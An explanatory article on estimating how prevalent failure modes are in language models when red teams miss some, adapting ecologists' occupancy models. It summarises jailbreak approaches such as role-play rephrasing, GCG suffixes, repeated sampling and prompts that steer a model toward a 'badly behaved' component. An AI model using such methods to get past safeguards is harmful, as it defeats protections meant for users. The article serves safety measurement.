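# Estimating how common vulnerabilities are in language models when red teams miss some of them

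## Why a red team that finds nothing leaves two explanations

Red teaming is the deliberate attempt, by people or by programs, to make a system behave in a way it should not. The practice dates from US military simulations of the 1960s, in which planners tried to anticipate Soviet threats, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). Developers and outside researchers now red-team language models, the programs that chatbots and coding assistants use to generate text in reply to a prompt. A red teamer might ask a model how to build a weapon, get a refusal, and then make the same request as part of a role-play. If the model now gives the instructions, the red teamer has found a failure mode, which is a defined kind of unwanted behaviour (here, giving instructions for a particular harm).

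When a red team doesn't find a failure, the model may not have it, or the red team may have missed it. Ecologists face the same ambiguity when they listen for toads at a pond and hear none. They have developed statistical methods called occupancy models, which use repeated surveys to separate the two explanations. Red-team results resemble ecologists' survey records, so these methods could in principle work for language models too.

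### Judges and attack success rates

A judge decides whether a response counts as a failure. The judge can be a person, a program that looks for refusal phrases, or another language model working from written criteria. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. Some studies instead calculate it as the share of requests for which at least one of several attempts succeeds.

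Red-teaming papers usually report an attack success rate. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 of these papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found that 66 did so. Most of the papers relied on automated judges, and only 13 used human annotation. When Wan and colleagues ran eight automated judges on identical responses to one attack, the rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, so a rate means little unless the reader knows which judge produced it.

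The number of attempts can be large. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), an early study with human red teamers, collected 38,961 attacks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), Maple, Yucel and colleagues put 264 harmful prompts to eight models, first unaltered and then rewritten as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

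### The same prompt can fail once and succeed later

A language model builds its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. The same model can therefore refuse a prompt on one try and give a harmful answer to it on another.

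Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured how many failures are missed when each prompt is sampled only a few times. They sampled five responses to each of 5,694 safety benchmark prompts from Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, and 771 prompts produced at least one unsafe response. In a separate run with 150 responses per prompt, 1,554 did. The share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%. For a second model, Gemma 3n E4B, the number of prompts with an unsafe response rose from 84 to 290, while the share of unsafe responses stayed at 0.63%.

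The two measures behave differently because a few samples per prompt, spread over thousands of prompts, are enough to estimate how often responses are unsafe overall, but not to find every prompt that can produce an unsafe response. A prompt that produces an unsafe response once in 50 times has about a 90% chance of producing none in five samples, but only about a 5% chance of producing none in 150. The automated judge may have flagged some of the extra prompts by mistake, since it agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 responses, and 150 samples give it many more chances to err. Still, a doubling is hard to explain by sampling noise, and it shows that five safe responses in a row are weak evidence that a prompt can't produce an unsafe one.

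150 isn't a natural stopping point either. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* describes a hypothetical jailbreak that looks entirely ineffective after thousands of attempts in testing, then works after perhaps a million in real use.

### Two kinds of zero

Ecologists survey sites, such as ponds, for a species that may be present or absent. Here, a site is one type of harmful request put to one version of a model, and a survey is one independent attempt to find the failure at that site. If every survey of a site finds nothing, the record is a row of zeros whether the failure is absent (a true zero) or present but missed (a false zero).

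Ecologists also know that the number of zeros in a dataset isn't enough to show what caused them. *Zero-Inflated Model Lab* (2026), a guide to modelling such data, warns that low expected counts can produce many zeros without any separate process that generates them. Similarly, a long list of sites where a red team found nothing is not in itself evidence that some sites lack the failure, because a failure that is present everywhere but rarely appears would also produce a long list.

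Missed failures lower the failure rate that a red team reports. For example, suppose a red team tests two models on the same number of request types, 100 each. Model A has the failure on 40 types, and each attempt on one of those has a 50% chance of finding it. Model B has the failure on only 20 types, but every attempt on those finds it.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Types of request with the failure | 40 | 20 |
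| Chance that one attempt finds it | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected number found, one attempt per type | 20 | 20 |
| Expected number found, two attempts per type | 30 | 20 |
| Expected number found, five attempts per type | about 39 | 20 |

After one attempt per type, the red team should expect to report 20% for both models. That is right for Model B. For Model A it is half the prevalence, which is the share of sites that have the failure. More generally, if each attempt at an affected site has the same probability *p* of finding the failure, and the red team makes *K* independent attempts at every site, then

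expected observed share = prevalence × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*].

The bracketed term is the probability of finding the failure at least once where it exists. It is below one unless detection is certain, so the observed share understates prevalence on average. If the judge makes no false detections, every site on the red team's list has the failure, so the observed share can't exceed prevalence. A judge that flags harmless responses can push the observed share above prevalence.

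In the MLCommons results, three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain prompts. Maple and colleagues offer several possible explanations, but the low rate alone does not show which is right. The models may be robust, or they may have failed to understand the rewritten prompts. The judge or the sampling settings may have affected the result. Or the models may have refused because the prompts looked like jailbreaks, whatever they asked for. In that case, the underlying failure could still be there, and an attack that looks less like a jailbreak might expose it.

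### Why ecologists began to repeat their visits

Wildlife ecologists were correcting for missed animals long before anyone red-teamed a language model. Kellner and Swihart (2014), in *Accounting for Imperfect Detection in Ecology*, trace this work back to Petersen and Lincoln, who used records of marked animals to correct simple counts. Marking animals is expensive, though, and a large monitoring programme often needs to know only which places a species occupies. In *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One*, MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002) proposed a cheaper method, which is to visit each site several times while its status stays fixed and use the pattern of detections to estimate how often a visit misses the species. They tested it on records from volunteers who listened for frogs and toads for three minutes after sundown at wetlands in Maryland.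 The volunteers heard American toads at 10 of 29 sites, or 34%, but the model estimated that about 49% of sites were occupied. For spring peepers, which were heard at many more sites, the correction was only from 83% to 85%. The toad estimate had a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so it was less biased than the raw count but still imprecise.

Kellner and Swihart examined 537 ecology articles in which detection was probably imperfect, and only 23% corrected for this or acknowledged it. Among the articles that reported detection probabilities, 70% had at least one below 0.5 per survey. Kellner and Swihart also applied the repeated-survey method to their own reading, with articles instead of places as the "sites". They both scored 143 of the articles, disagreed on 10, and used the overlap to estimate how often a reader misses a correction that is there.

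### When attack success rates can be compared

If observed rates mix the presence of a failure with the effort spent looking for it, then comparing the rates of two models is risky. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make a broader version of this argument. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of some underlying probability and ask when two such estimates support a conclusion about which system is safer or which attack is stronger. They give two conditions that together are sufficient:

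- **Conceptual coherence.** The underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. A two-year survival rate for one drug and a three-year rate for another would fail this test, however large the trials.
- **Measurement validity.** The reported rates must accurately measure those probabilities, which requires suitable test prompts and a judge whose errors do not distort the comparison.

A study can make the underlying probability explicit by specifying what counts as success, what population of harmful requests it concerns, and what resources and information the attacker has.

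Their main example of incoherence comes from a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from Meta. One attack, GCG, searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt. The other, Generation Exploitation, leaves the prompt alone and varies the sampling settings. The reported success rates were 0.31 for GCG and 0.89 for Generation Exploitation. But GCG got one response per request, while Generation Exploitation got eight under each of 49 settings and kept the most promising of the 392. With 392 tries, a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 0.98 probability of succeeding at least once. The gap between the two reported rates therefore cannot show which attack is better.

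Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repetition alone succeeds. They sent each of 160 prompts from another study, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The original study had reported 31% for the same model with one response per prompt, and 88% for the best of its 17 jailbreak methods. Plain repetition came close to that best method, although the 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable because the judges were not identical.

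In a related experiment, the average success rate of a single response stayed near 0.2 at all but the highest temperatures, but the spread across prompts changed. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Over dozens of samples, those small chances add up. A prompt that looks safe at one temperature may therefore not be safe at another, which matters for any claim that a failure is absent.

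A comparison can be invalid even when the attack budgets match. The same researchers examined a published set of ten "harmful" prompts about political activities and found only one whose answer would clearly violate the policy the prompt was meant to test. They also show that two equally vulnerable systems can get different rates from a judge with the same overall accuracy on both, if the judge makes different kinds of error on each.

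They acknowledge that the argument has a limit, because many red teams want examples of failures and aren't trying to measure a rate. One confirmed failure proves that the failure exists, however many attempts it took. But a report of no failures depends on the search, so it needs to state at least who looked, how, and how many times. Even a valid comparison of success rates may not show which model has more failures. Models A and B in the example above have equal expected success rates under the same attack, judge and budget, but one has twice as many failures.

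### Whether anyone has tried the method on language models

Searches of preprint servers and the web in December 2026 found no published work that fits an occupancy model to red-team data. They mostly found the reverse, AI assisting with wildlife surveys, as in *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* (2026). An unpublished or oddly titled attempt may exist, and there are several closely related works.

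Broadwater and Broadwater have the most suitable data, which come from sampling each prompt repeatedly. They give each prompt its own failure probability and predict which prompts with no observed failures should be tested further. For Qwen, 40.8% of the tenth they ranked riskiest later failed, compared with 16.0% of all the prompts that had not failed before, so these prompts clearly did not all have the same risk of failing. Their model has no separate category for prompts that cannot fail, and they do not estimate how many there are.

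Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how far belief should shift towards safety when a red team finds nothing. Kaur's formulas take as inputs how often the procedure would elicit harm from a risky model and how often it would do so from an acceptable one. An occupancy model would instead try to estimate a detection rate from the repeated attempts.

Other related methods are also adapted from the study of animal populations, but they are used to count different things. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) builds on a classic method for estimating the chance that the next animal belongs to a species nobody has yet seen. It puts an upper bound on the chance that the next session with an AI system will reveal a new kind of failure, and the bound stays valid no matter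 when the developer decides to stop testing. This is useful for deciding when to release a product. It is less informative about a specific failure that a determined attacker might trigger but ordinary users almost never would.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) uses capture-recapture, the family of methods from which MacKenzie and colleagues developed theirs. Capture-recapture estimates the size of a hidden population from the overlap between incomplete lists, which here are logs of an AI agent's actions. In the main live test, the 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, or 269 of 300 if the runs set aside for integrity problems are counted as misses. But in simulations where the logs were somewhat more likely to lose certain kinds of action, the interval contained the true count only 18.7% of the time, and nothing in the output indicated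 the problem. Theodoro also cites an earlier use of capture-recapture to estimate how complete a security audit by language models was. That use is close to red teaming, but it counts missed findings and does not estimate the share of sites with a given failure.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses the most closely related mathematics. Each item has a hidden yes-or-no state, a language model rates it several times, and the statistical model estimates the share of true yeses and the rates of false acceptance and false rejection. If the false acceptance rate is zero, the simplest version becomes the basic occupancy model. However, the paper applies its model to ratings of whether benchmark answers match a reference, which involve no attacks.

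## The occupancy model and how repeated surveys identify it

An occupancy model treats survey results as the outcome of two chance events. First, each site has the failure with probability ψ (psi), the presence probability, which ecologists call occupancy. Second, each survey of an affected site finds the failure with probability *p*, the detection probability, and misses it with probability 1 − *p*. Surveys of an unaffected site find nothing. The red team sees only the survey results, and fitting the model means estimating ψ and *p* from them.

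ψ is close to prevalence but not quite the same. If a red team draws 100 types of request at random from a large pool, ψ describes the pool and prevalence describes the 100.

### The probability of a detection history

Ecologists write the results for each site as a detection history, a row of ones (found) and zeros (not found). Suppose five surveys of a site give 01010. The site must have the failure, because two surveys found it, and the probability of that is ψ. The first survey then missed it, the second found it, and so on. MacKenzie and colleagues multiply these probabilities together:

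Pr(01010) = ψ × (1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₃) × *p*₄ × (1 − *p*₅).

The subscripts allow each survey to have its own detection probability. If all five probabilities are equal, the expression simplifies to ψ*p*²(1 − *p*)³, and only the number of detections matters, not their order. If a survey never took place, its factor drops out, so sites can have different numbers of surveys.

The history 00000 can come about in two ways, so its probability is a sum:

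Pr(00000) = ψ(1 − *p*)^5 + (1 − ψ).

Here ψ(1 − *p*)^5 is the probability that the failure is present and all five surveys miss it, and 1 − ψ is the probability that it is absent. If ψ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.3, for example, these probabilities are about 0.084 and 0.5. About 58% of sites should then show five zeros, and about one in seven of those sites has the failure.

The next step is to combine the sites. If the sites are independent of each other, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the histories. Suppose that *N* sites each receive *K* surveys, that *n* of the sites have at least one detection, and that there are *d* detections in total. With the same *p* throughout, and leaving the order of the detections aside,

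*L*(ψ, *p*) = ψ^*n* × *p*^*d* × (1 − *p*)^(*nK* − *d*) × [ψ(1 − *p*)^*K* + (1 − ψ)]^(*N* − *n*).

This is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data for given values of ψ and *p*. Each of the *n* sites with a detection contributes a factor of ψ, each of the *d* successful surveys at those sites contributes a factor of *p*, and each of the *nK* − *d* unsuccessful ones contributes a factor of 1 − *p*. The term in square brackets is the probability of an all-zero history, and it appears once for each of the other *N* − *n* sites. The usual estimates of ψ and *p* are the values that maximize *L*, which can be found with a spreadsheet.

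### Why one survey per site is not enough

With one survey per site, the only possible histories are 1, with probability ψ*p*, and 0, with probability ψ(1 − *p*) + (1 − ψ) = 1 − ψ*p*. Both depend only on the product of ψ and *p*. If a red team tries 100 types of request once each and 20 attempts succeed, then ψ*p* is probably near 0.2, but ψ = 0.2 with *p* = 1 fits exactly as well as ψ = 1 with *p* = 0.2. Testing thousands more types would make the estimate of the product more precise but still wouldn't separate ψ from *p*. The two parameters are not identifiable from such data, meaning that different values of them predict the same results. *Designing occupancy studies* (MacKenzie and Royle, 2005) notes that only information from elsewhere would solve this.

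A second survey of each site separates them. In the earlier example, one attempt per type was expected to find 20 types in both Model A and Model B. After two attempts per type, Model A (ψ = 0.4, *p* = 0.5) should have 10 types with two successes, 20 with one and 70 with none. Model B (ψ = 0.2, *p* = 1) should have 20 types with two successes, 0 with one and 80 with none. The types with exactly one success distinguish the two models, because in each of them one attempt missed a failure that was there.

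The probability that two surveys of a site both succeed is ψ*p*², and the probability that the first one succeeds is ψ*p*. Dividing the first probability by the second gives *p*. So *p* is the success rate of further surveys at sites where a survey has already succeeded, and ψ is the overall success rate divided by *p*. If 15% of all surveys succeed, but 29% succeed at sites where another survey has found the failure, then ψ is about 0.15/0.29, or roughly a half. If an earlier success made no difference to the success rate, the estimate of ψ would be one.

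The attack success rate, when it is the share of all attempts that succeed, is therefore an estimate of ψ*p*. The other common version, the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds, has a similar problem. It estimates ψθ, where θ is the probability of at least one detection at an affected site, as in the earlier formula for the observed share:

θ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

An analyst who has only that share can't tell how far below the truth it is. Guillera-Arroita, Lahoz-Monfort and colleagues make this point about wildlife surveys in *Ignoring Imperfect Detection in Biological Surveys Is Dangerous*. A red team that runs several attempts per request but publishes only whether any of them worked leaves out the information needed to estimate ψ and *p* separately.

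*Two-stage approaches to the analysis of occupancy data I* (Karavarsamis and Huggins, 2018) shows that the likelihood splits into two parts. One part contains only the product ψθ, whose best estimate is the observed share *n*/*N*. The other contains only *p* and uses only the sites with at least one detection. An analyst can therefore estimate *p* from the sites where the failure was detected, use it to calculate θ, and divide *n*/*N* by θ to estimate ψ. This gives the same result as maximising the full likelihood. Sites with no detections don't contribute to the estimate of *p*, so the analyst has to assume that undetected failures are as easy to find as the detected ones were.

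### A worked example with 100 types of request

In this invented example, a red team tests one version of a language model on 100 types of harmful request, running four independent campaigns against each type. A campaign is a whole red-team effort that starts fresh, and its later prompts may depend on earlier replies. Each campaign counts as one survey, and it breaks a type if it gets the harmful answer. Of the 100 types, 62 are never broken, 21 are broken by one campaign, 13 by two, 4 by three and none by all four.

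The observed share is 38 out of 100, or 0.38. The campaigns succeeded 21 + 26 + 12 = 59 times out of 400, an attack success rate of 14.75%.

The estimate of *p* comes from the 38 broken types. They faced 38 × 4 = 152 campaigns, of which 59 succeeded, or about 39%. That is too high for *p*, because a type only gets into this group if at least one campaign broke it, and vulnerable types that survived all four by luck are missing from it. The formulas that Guillera-Arroita and colleagues give correct for this. The estimate of *p* is the value that satisfies

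*p* / [1 − (1 − *p*)^4] = 59/152 ≈ 0.388.

Trial and error is enough to solve it. The left side is 0.395 for *p* = 0.30, 0.383 for *p* = 0.28, and 0.388 for *p* = 0.289. So a campaign has about a 29% chance of breaking a vulnerable type, and four campaigns have a chance of θ = 1 − 0.711^4 ≈ 0.744 of breaking it at least once. Then

ψ = 0.38 / 0.744 ≈ 0.51.

The model's estimate is that about 51 of the 100 types are vulnerable, 13 more than the red team found.

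Someone might object that all 100 types could be vulnerable, with campaigns that succeed only 14.75% of the time. That would give the same attack success rate, but it predicts a different pattern of repeats:

| Times broken | Types in the example | Expected if ψ = 0.51 and *p* = 0.29 | Expected if ψ = 1 and *p* = 0.1475 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 62.0 | 52.8 |
| 1 | 21 | 21.2 | 36.6 |
| 2 | 13 | 12.9 | 9.5 |
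| 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

If every type were vulnerable and equally hard to break, the successes would be spread over more types, with more types broken once and fewer broken two or three times. The data are about 1,300 times more probable under the fitted values than under that assumption. But this comparison only rules out the case where every type is vulnerable and equally hard to break. If every type were vulnerable but some were much harder to break than others, the successes could cluster in the same way.

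The estimate of 0.51 is also imprecise. MacKenzie and Royle give its approximate variance for large samples:

Var = (ψ/*N*) × [(1 − ψ) + (1 − θ) / (θ − *Kp*(1 − *p*)^(*K* − 1))].

The term 1 − ψ remains even when detection is perfect, and the fraction after it accounts for missed detections. In the example they are 0.49 and 0.78, so missed detections account for more than half of the variance. The standard error is about 0.08, compared with 0.05 if every campaign against a vulnerable type succeeded. A rough 95% interval for ψ runs from 0.35 to 0.67. At least 38 of the 100 types tested are vulnerable, but the interval extends below 0.38 because it is for the pool that the types came from.

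### The chance that a type nobody broke is vulnerable

A developer may care less about the total than about one type of request that survived all four campaigns. If about 13 of the 62 unbroken types are vulnerable, the chance for any one of them is 13/62, or 21%. The general formula divides the "present but missed" part of the all-zero probability by the whole:

Pr(present | *K* surveys, no detection) = ψ(1 − *p*)^*K* / [ψ(1 − *p*)^*K* + (1 − ψ)].

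In the example, this is 0.131/0.62 ≈ 0.21. Four failed campaigns therefore lower the estimated chance that a type is vulnerable from 51% to about 21%.

Wintle, Walshe and colleagues, in *Designing occupancy surveys and interpreting non-detection when observations are imperfect*, derive this formula from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. They warn against the common mistake of treating the chance of missing a species that is present as the chance that it is present after a miss. Suppose each survey has a 50% chance of finding a species where it occurs. Six surveys will all miss it with probability 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. The chance that a site with six misses is occupied also depends on how common the species is. It is about 0.5% if the species lives at one in four similar sites, and about 4.5% if it lives at three in four.

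The mistake makes little difference in the red-team example because ψ is close to a half. The chance that four campaigns all miss a vulnerable type is 26%, fairly close to the correct 21%. But for a failure that affects only 5% of types, with the same *p*, the correct figure would be a little over 1%.

The 21% depends on an estimate of *p* with a standard error of about 0.05. Raising or lowering *p* by that much, while keeping the 38 broken types fixed, gives a range of roughly 15% to 30%. The 21% is also an average, because the simple model cannot distinguish between unbroken types and so assigns the same figure to all 62.

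### How much data the method needs

MacKenzie and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, for which they knew the true values. They varied the number of sites (20, 40 or 60), ψ (0.5, 0.7 or 0.9), *p* (0.1, 0.3 or 0.5), the number of surveys per site (2, 5 or 10) and the chance that a survey was missing (0, 0.1 or 0.2). They simulated 500 datasets for each of the 243 combinations.

When *p* was at least 0.3 and each site had at least five surveys, the estimates of ψ were reasonably unbiased in every scenario. With only two surveys per site, *p* had to be 0.5 for this, and even then the standard error was about twice as large as with five. Losing 20% of the surveys raised the standard error by only 11% on average.

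Estimates of ψ were least reliable when detection probabilities were low. They tended to be too high when the true value was 0.5 or 0.7 and too low when it was 0.9, and in some scenarios they drifted towards one. The standard errors did not reveal this problem. MacKenzie and colleagues calculated them by bootstrapping, which means drawing sites from the dataset at random with replacement, refitting the model, and repeating this many times to see how much the estimate varies. If nearly every refit gives a value close to one, the standard error is small even if the estimate is wrong. MacKenzie and colleagues advise caution when the estimate of ψ is very close to one and *p* is below 0.15, especially with fewer than seven surveys per site.

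Karavarsamis and Huggins tested a lower *p* of 0.05. With 100 sites, five surveys each and a true ψ of 0.6, the median estimate was 0.475 after they excluded runs in which the estimate reached one. Ten surveys per site raised the median to 0.587. Adding sites also helped. With 1,000 sites, five surveys each and a true ψ of 0.4, the median was 0.407, though individual estimates were typically about 0.12 too high or too low.

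These requirements are hard for red teaming to meet if a survey is a single prompt. A jailbreak that works once in a million attempts has a detection probability far below any in these simulations. A whole campaign is much more likely to find a failure than a single prompt, which is one reason to use campaigns as surveys. The simulated datasets also satisfied the model's assumptions by construction, so they show how much data the method needs when those assumptions hold. They don't test whether the assumptions hold for any real red team.

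### Why the estimate sometimes reaches one

Guillera-Arroita and colleagues state exactly when the estimate of ψ is one. It happens when

(*N* − *n*)/*N* < (1 − *d*/(*NK*))^*K*.

The left side is the share of sites with no detections. The right side is the share that would have none if every site had the failure and each survey detected it at the overall success rate. The model estimates that some sites lack the failure only when the left side is larger. Otherwise, misses alone can account for all the sites with no detections.

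In the red-team example, the left side is 0.62 and the right side is 0.528, so the estimate stays below one. If the same 59 successes had been spread over 48 types, with 38 broken once, 9 twice and 1 three times, the left side would be 0.52. The estimate of ψ would then jump from 0.51 to 1, meaning that all of the types are vulnerable rather than about half. The attack success rate would still be 14.75%, and only 17 types would need a different number of successes.

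Ecologists have argued about how serious this is. In *Fitting and Interpreting Occupancy Models*, Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly (2013) fitted the model to data on two Australian birds, the brown thornbill and the yellow-rumped thornbill, with two visits to each woodland patch. Observers rarely detected the yellow-rumped thornbill on both visits, and its fitted presence probabilities swung between zero and one. Welsh and colleagues also showed that one of the two equations solved to fit the model always has a solution at ψ = 1, whatever the data.

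In their 2014 reply, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues accept that small, sparse datasets give poor estimates, but they argue that the extra solution is mostly harmless. It maximizes the likelihood only if the condition above holds, and fitting software can avoid it by starting from several different values. They repeated one of Welsh and colleagues' simulations, with 55 sites and two surveys each, and none of the 5,000 datasets gave an estimate of one for every site. Welsh and colleagues had reported 12 such datasets. They had also reported 120 with an estimate of zero for every site, which is impossible if any survey detected the species. Guillera-Arroita and colleagues suggest that the software used in the original simulation was probably at fault.

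On this point the reply is convincing, since anyone can check the condition against a dataset. But it doesn't help a red team with sparse data. If only a few campaigns succeed and hardly any type is broken twice, an occupancy estimate of one mostly reflects the lack of repeat successes.

### What the frog and toad records add

In the Maryland wetlands, the correction raised the estimated share of occupied sites from 0.34 to 0.49 for American toads, but only from 0.83 to 0.85 for spring peepers. Dividing the observed share by the corrected estimate gives the chance that volunteers would detect the species at an occupied site in at least one of their visits, which was about 70% for toads and about 97% for peepers. Sites averaged a similar number of visits for each species (8.9 for toads and 9.6 for peepers), so most of the difference came from how easy each species was to hear. Unlike simulations,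 these data can't be used to validate the method, because nobody knows which ponds really had toads.

MacKenzie and colleagues also compared four versions of the model for each species, with and without effects of habitat and temperature. For toads, the estimate of ψ was 0.49 or 0.50 in all four. For peepers, the versions in which detection depended on temperature fitted far better, but the estimate was 0.84 or 0.85 in every version. When surveys find a species almost everywhere it lives, errors in modelling detection have little effect on the estimate of ψ.

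### What the model assumes

The likelihood depends on four assumptions:

- Closure. No site gains or loses the failure between its surveys. For a red team, this means that nobody changes the language model or its safeguards partway through. MacKenzie and colleagues kept only the records between each species' first and last detection of the season, so that the frogs and toads were there to be heard throughout. Ecologists generally expect violations to push the estimate above the share of sites occupied at any one moment, according to *Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys*. The manual for PRESENCE, a program for fitting these models from USGS, the US Geological Survey, allows one exception. If an animal comes and goes at random, the method still works, but ψ becomes the probability that the animal uses the site at all.
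- No false detections. Every recorded success is real. The model treats a type with one success in four campaigns as certainly vulnerable, so a single mistake by the judge is enough to add a vulnerable type to the data.
- Independence. Sites don't affect each other, and surveys of the same site don't affect each other once its true status is fixed. That last condition, which *Modeling complex species-environment relationships through spatially-varying coefficient occupancy models* (2023) spells out, is important because the results at a site should be correlated overall. A success shows that the failure is there, which makes another success more likely. The model attributes all of this clustering to presence. If a second campaign reuses a prompt that worked in the first, successes cluster for a different reason, and the estimate of *p* comes out too high and that of ψ too low.
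- No unexplained heterogeneity. All affected sites have the same *p*, apart from differences that recorded variables explain. If some are harder than others for unrecorded reasons, the estimate of ψ will be too low, as the USGS manual warns. Unexplained differences in ψ itself matter less. The model should then estimate the average, as long as those differences are unrelated to detection.

Data can sometimes show that one of these assumptions has failed. Karavarsamis and Huggins describe a second way to estimate *p*, which is to take the detection rate in only the surveys that follow the first detection at each site. If *p* is constant, this should roughly agree with the maximum-likelihood estimate. For growling grass frogs at 27 Australian sites with four visits each, they got 0.889 from the visits after the first detection and 0.780 from the full data. They suggest that the frogs may have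 been harder to detect the first time than afterwards. The estimate of ψ was 0.56 either way, because four visits at such high detection rates miss almost no occupied sites. The same proportional error would matter more for a red team with a *p* of 0.29. It would raise *p* to about 0.33, lower ψ from 0.51 to 0.48, and cut the chance that an unbroken type is vulnerable from 21% to about 15%.

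## What it means for a random system to have a failure mode

The estimate of 0.51 in the worked example implies that about half of the request types lack the failure. A similar statement about toads is easy to understand because a pond either has toads or doesn't. The meaning is less clear for a language model that picks its words at random. One can even argue that every language model has every failure, in which case ψ is always one and doesn't need to be estimated.

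### The argument that every failure is present

The argument has four premises:

1. At every step, the model gives every token a positive probability. It first computes a score for each token, and a function called softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. Since *e* to any power is positive, no token's probability is exactly zero, as *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) notes.
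2. Every finite text therefore has a positive probability. To get it, multiply the probabilities of the text's tokens by the probability that the model then stops. For a transformer, the standard design for language models, the same work proves that the stopping probability stays above some fixed positive number however long the text is.
3. For every failure mode, at least one finite text would count as that failure.
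4. A failure is present if the model has any positive probability of producing it.

It follows that every site has every failure, and that a red team that finds nothing has always missed something.

The first two premises are sound for a transformer that samples from its full distribution. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) also proves that such a model stops with probability one, so finite texts account for all of the probability. Some older designs can generate text forever. Training also discourages near-zero probabilities. The penalty for a token in the training text is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) suggests that models therefore put a little probability on every word.

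Premise 4 is the weak one. An untrained program that picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 gives any particular 300-token text a positive probability, about 10^−1410. By premise 4, this program has every failure mode that a language model could have, including writing accurate instructions for a weapon. A definition that doesn't distinguish this program from a dangerous model is no use for safety testing.

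### Exact zeros from sampling rules and filters

One reply attacks the first premise. Many systems don't sample from the full distribution, but cut off the unlikely tokens first. If *A* is the set of tokens that the rule allows at some step, and *Z* is their total probability, the new probabilities are

*P*_trunc(*x*) = *P*(*x*)/*Z* if *x* is in *A*, and 0 otherwise.

Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p* (a setting, unrelated to the detection probability). Hewitt and colleagues give an example from GPT-2 large, an early OpenAI model, which assigns "Trump" a probability of 0.96 when a document begins with "Donald". Top-p sampling at 0.95 removes every other word, so a document that begins "Donald Duck" becomes impossible. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most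 likely token, so in principle each prompt has only one possible response.

A filter outside the model can also reduce an output's probability of reaching users to zero. If a program deletes every response that contains a certain phrase, users will never see that phrase, however likely the model is to generate it.

These zero probabilities are real and refute the objection as stated, but each one that comes from a sampling rule holds only for a particular prompt. If a model almost always refuses a plain request, truncation may remove every token that could begin a harmful answer. Rephrasing the request as role-play can make those tokens likely enough to be allowed again. Temperature zero has the same weakness, because an attacker needs only one prompt whose single response is harmful.

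Truncation may not prevent harmful answers even to plain requests. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sampled a small Llama 2 model with both kinds of truncation (*k* = 40 and *p* = 0.9). When they repeated unaltered harmful requests, half of the requests still led to answers that their strictest judge counted as successes.

A filter can easily block one phrase, but a failure mode usually covers a huge number of texts that share a meaning, and a filter for meaning makes mistakes. Anthropic describes a classifier that evaluates each response together with the prompt that led to it. In tests with human red teamers, it cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but did not eliminate them.

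### A stronger objection, about prompts

The softmax argument only shows that harmful texts have some probability, which could be too small to matter. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that a suitable prompt can make unwanted behaviour likely.

They treat a language model as a mixture of two components, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

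*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊.

Here α is the weight of the badly behaved component before anyone enters a prompt. The attacker writes a prompt that looks like the output of that component. Each sentence is evidence, as far as the model's predictions are concerned, that the rest of the text will be similar. If the two components are different enough, each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of bad behaviour by about *e*^β on average, where β measures how easy they are to tell apart. The odds start near α, so they become even after about log(1/α)/β sentences. The theorem guarantees that a prompt of length

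(1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

is enough to bring the whole model's average behaviour within ε of the bad component's limit, on a scale from −1 to +1.

This is serious because the number of sentences an attacker needs grows only logarithmically as α shrinks. In experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at between 18 and 30, so α is somewhere between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. Their estimates of β ranged from 5 to 20. If safety training made α a million times smaller, the attacker would need only log(1,000,000)/β more sentences, which is between 0.7 and 2.8. Generating 100 responses and showing the user only the best-behaved one would add less than one sentence to the prompt the attacker needs. Greedy decoding (temperature zero) and top-p sampling don't prevent the effect, because the prompt shifts the whole distribution towards the bad component.

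They also tried the attack on Llama 2 13B Chat. They fine-tuned a second copy of the model to express the opposite of agreeableness, and used its sentences as the prompt. The fitted curve predicted a change after about three sentences, and the chat model's behaviour changed at around that length. A default prompt telling the model to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

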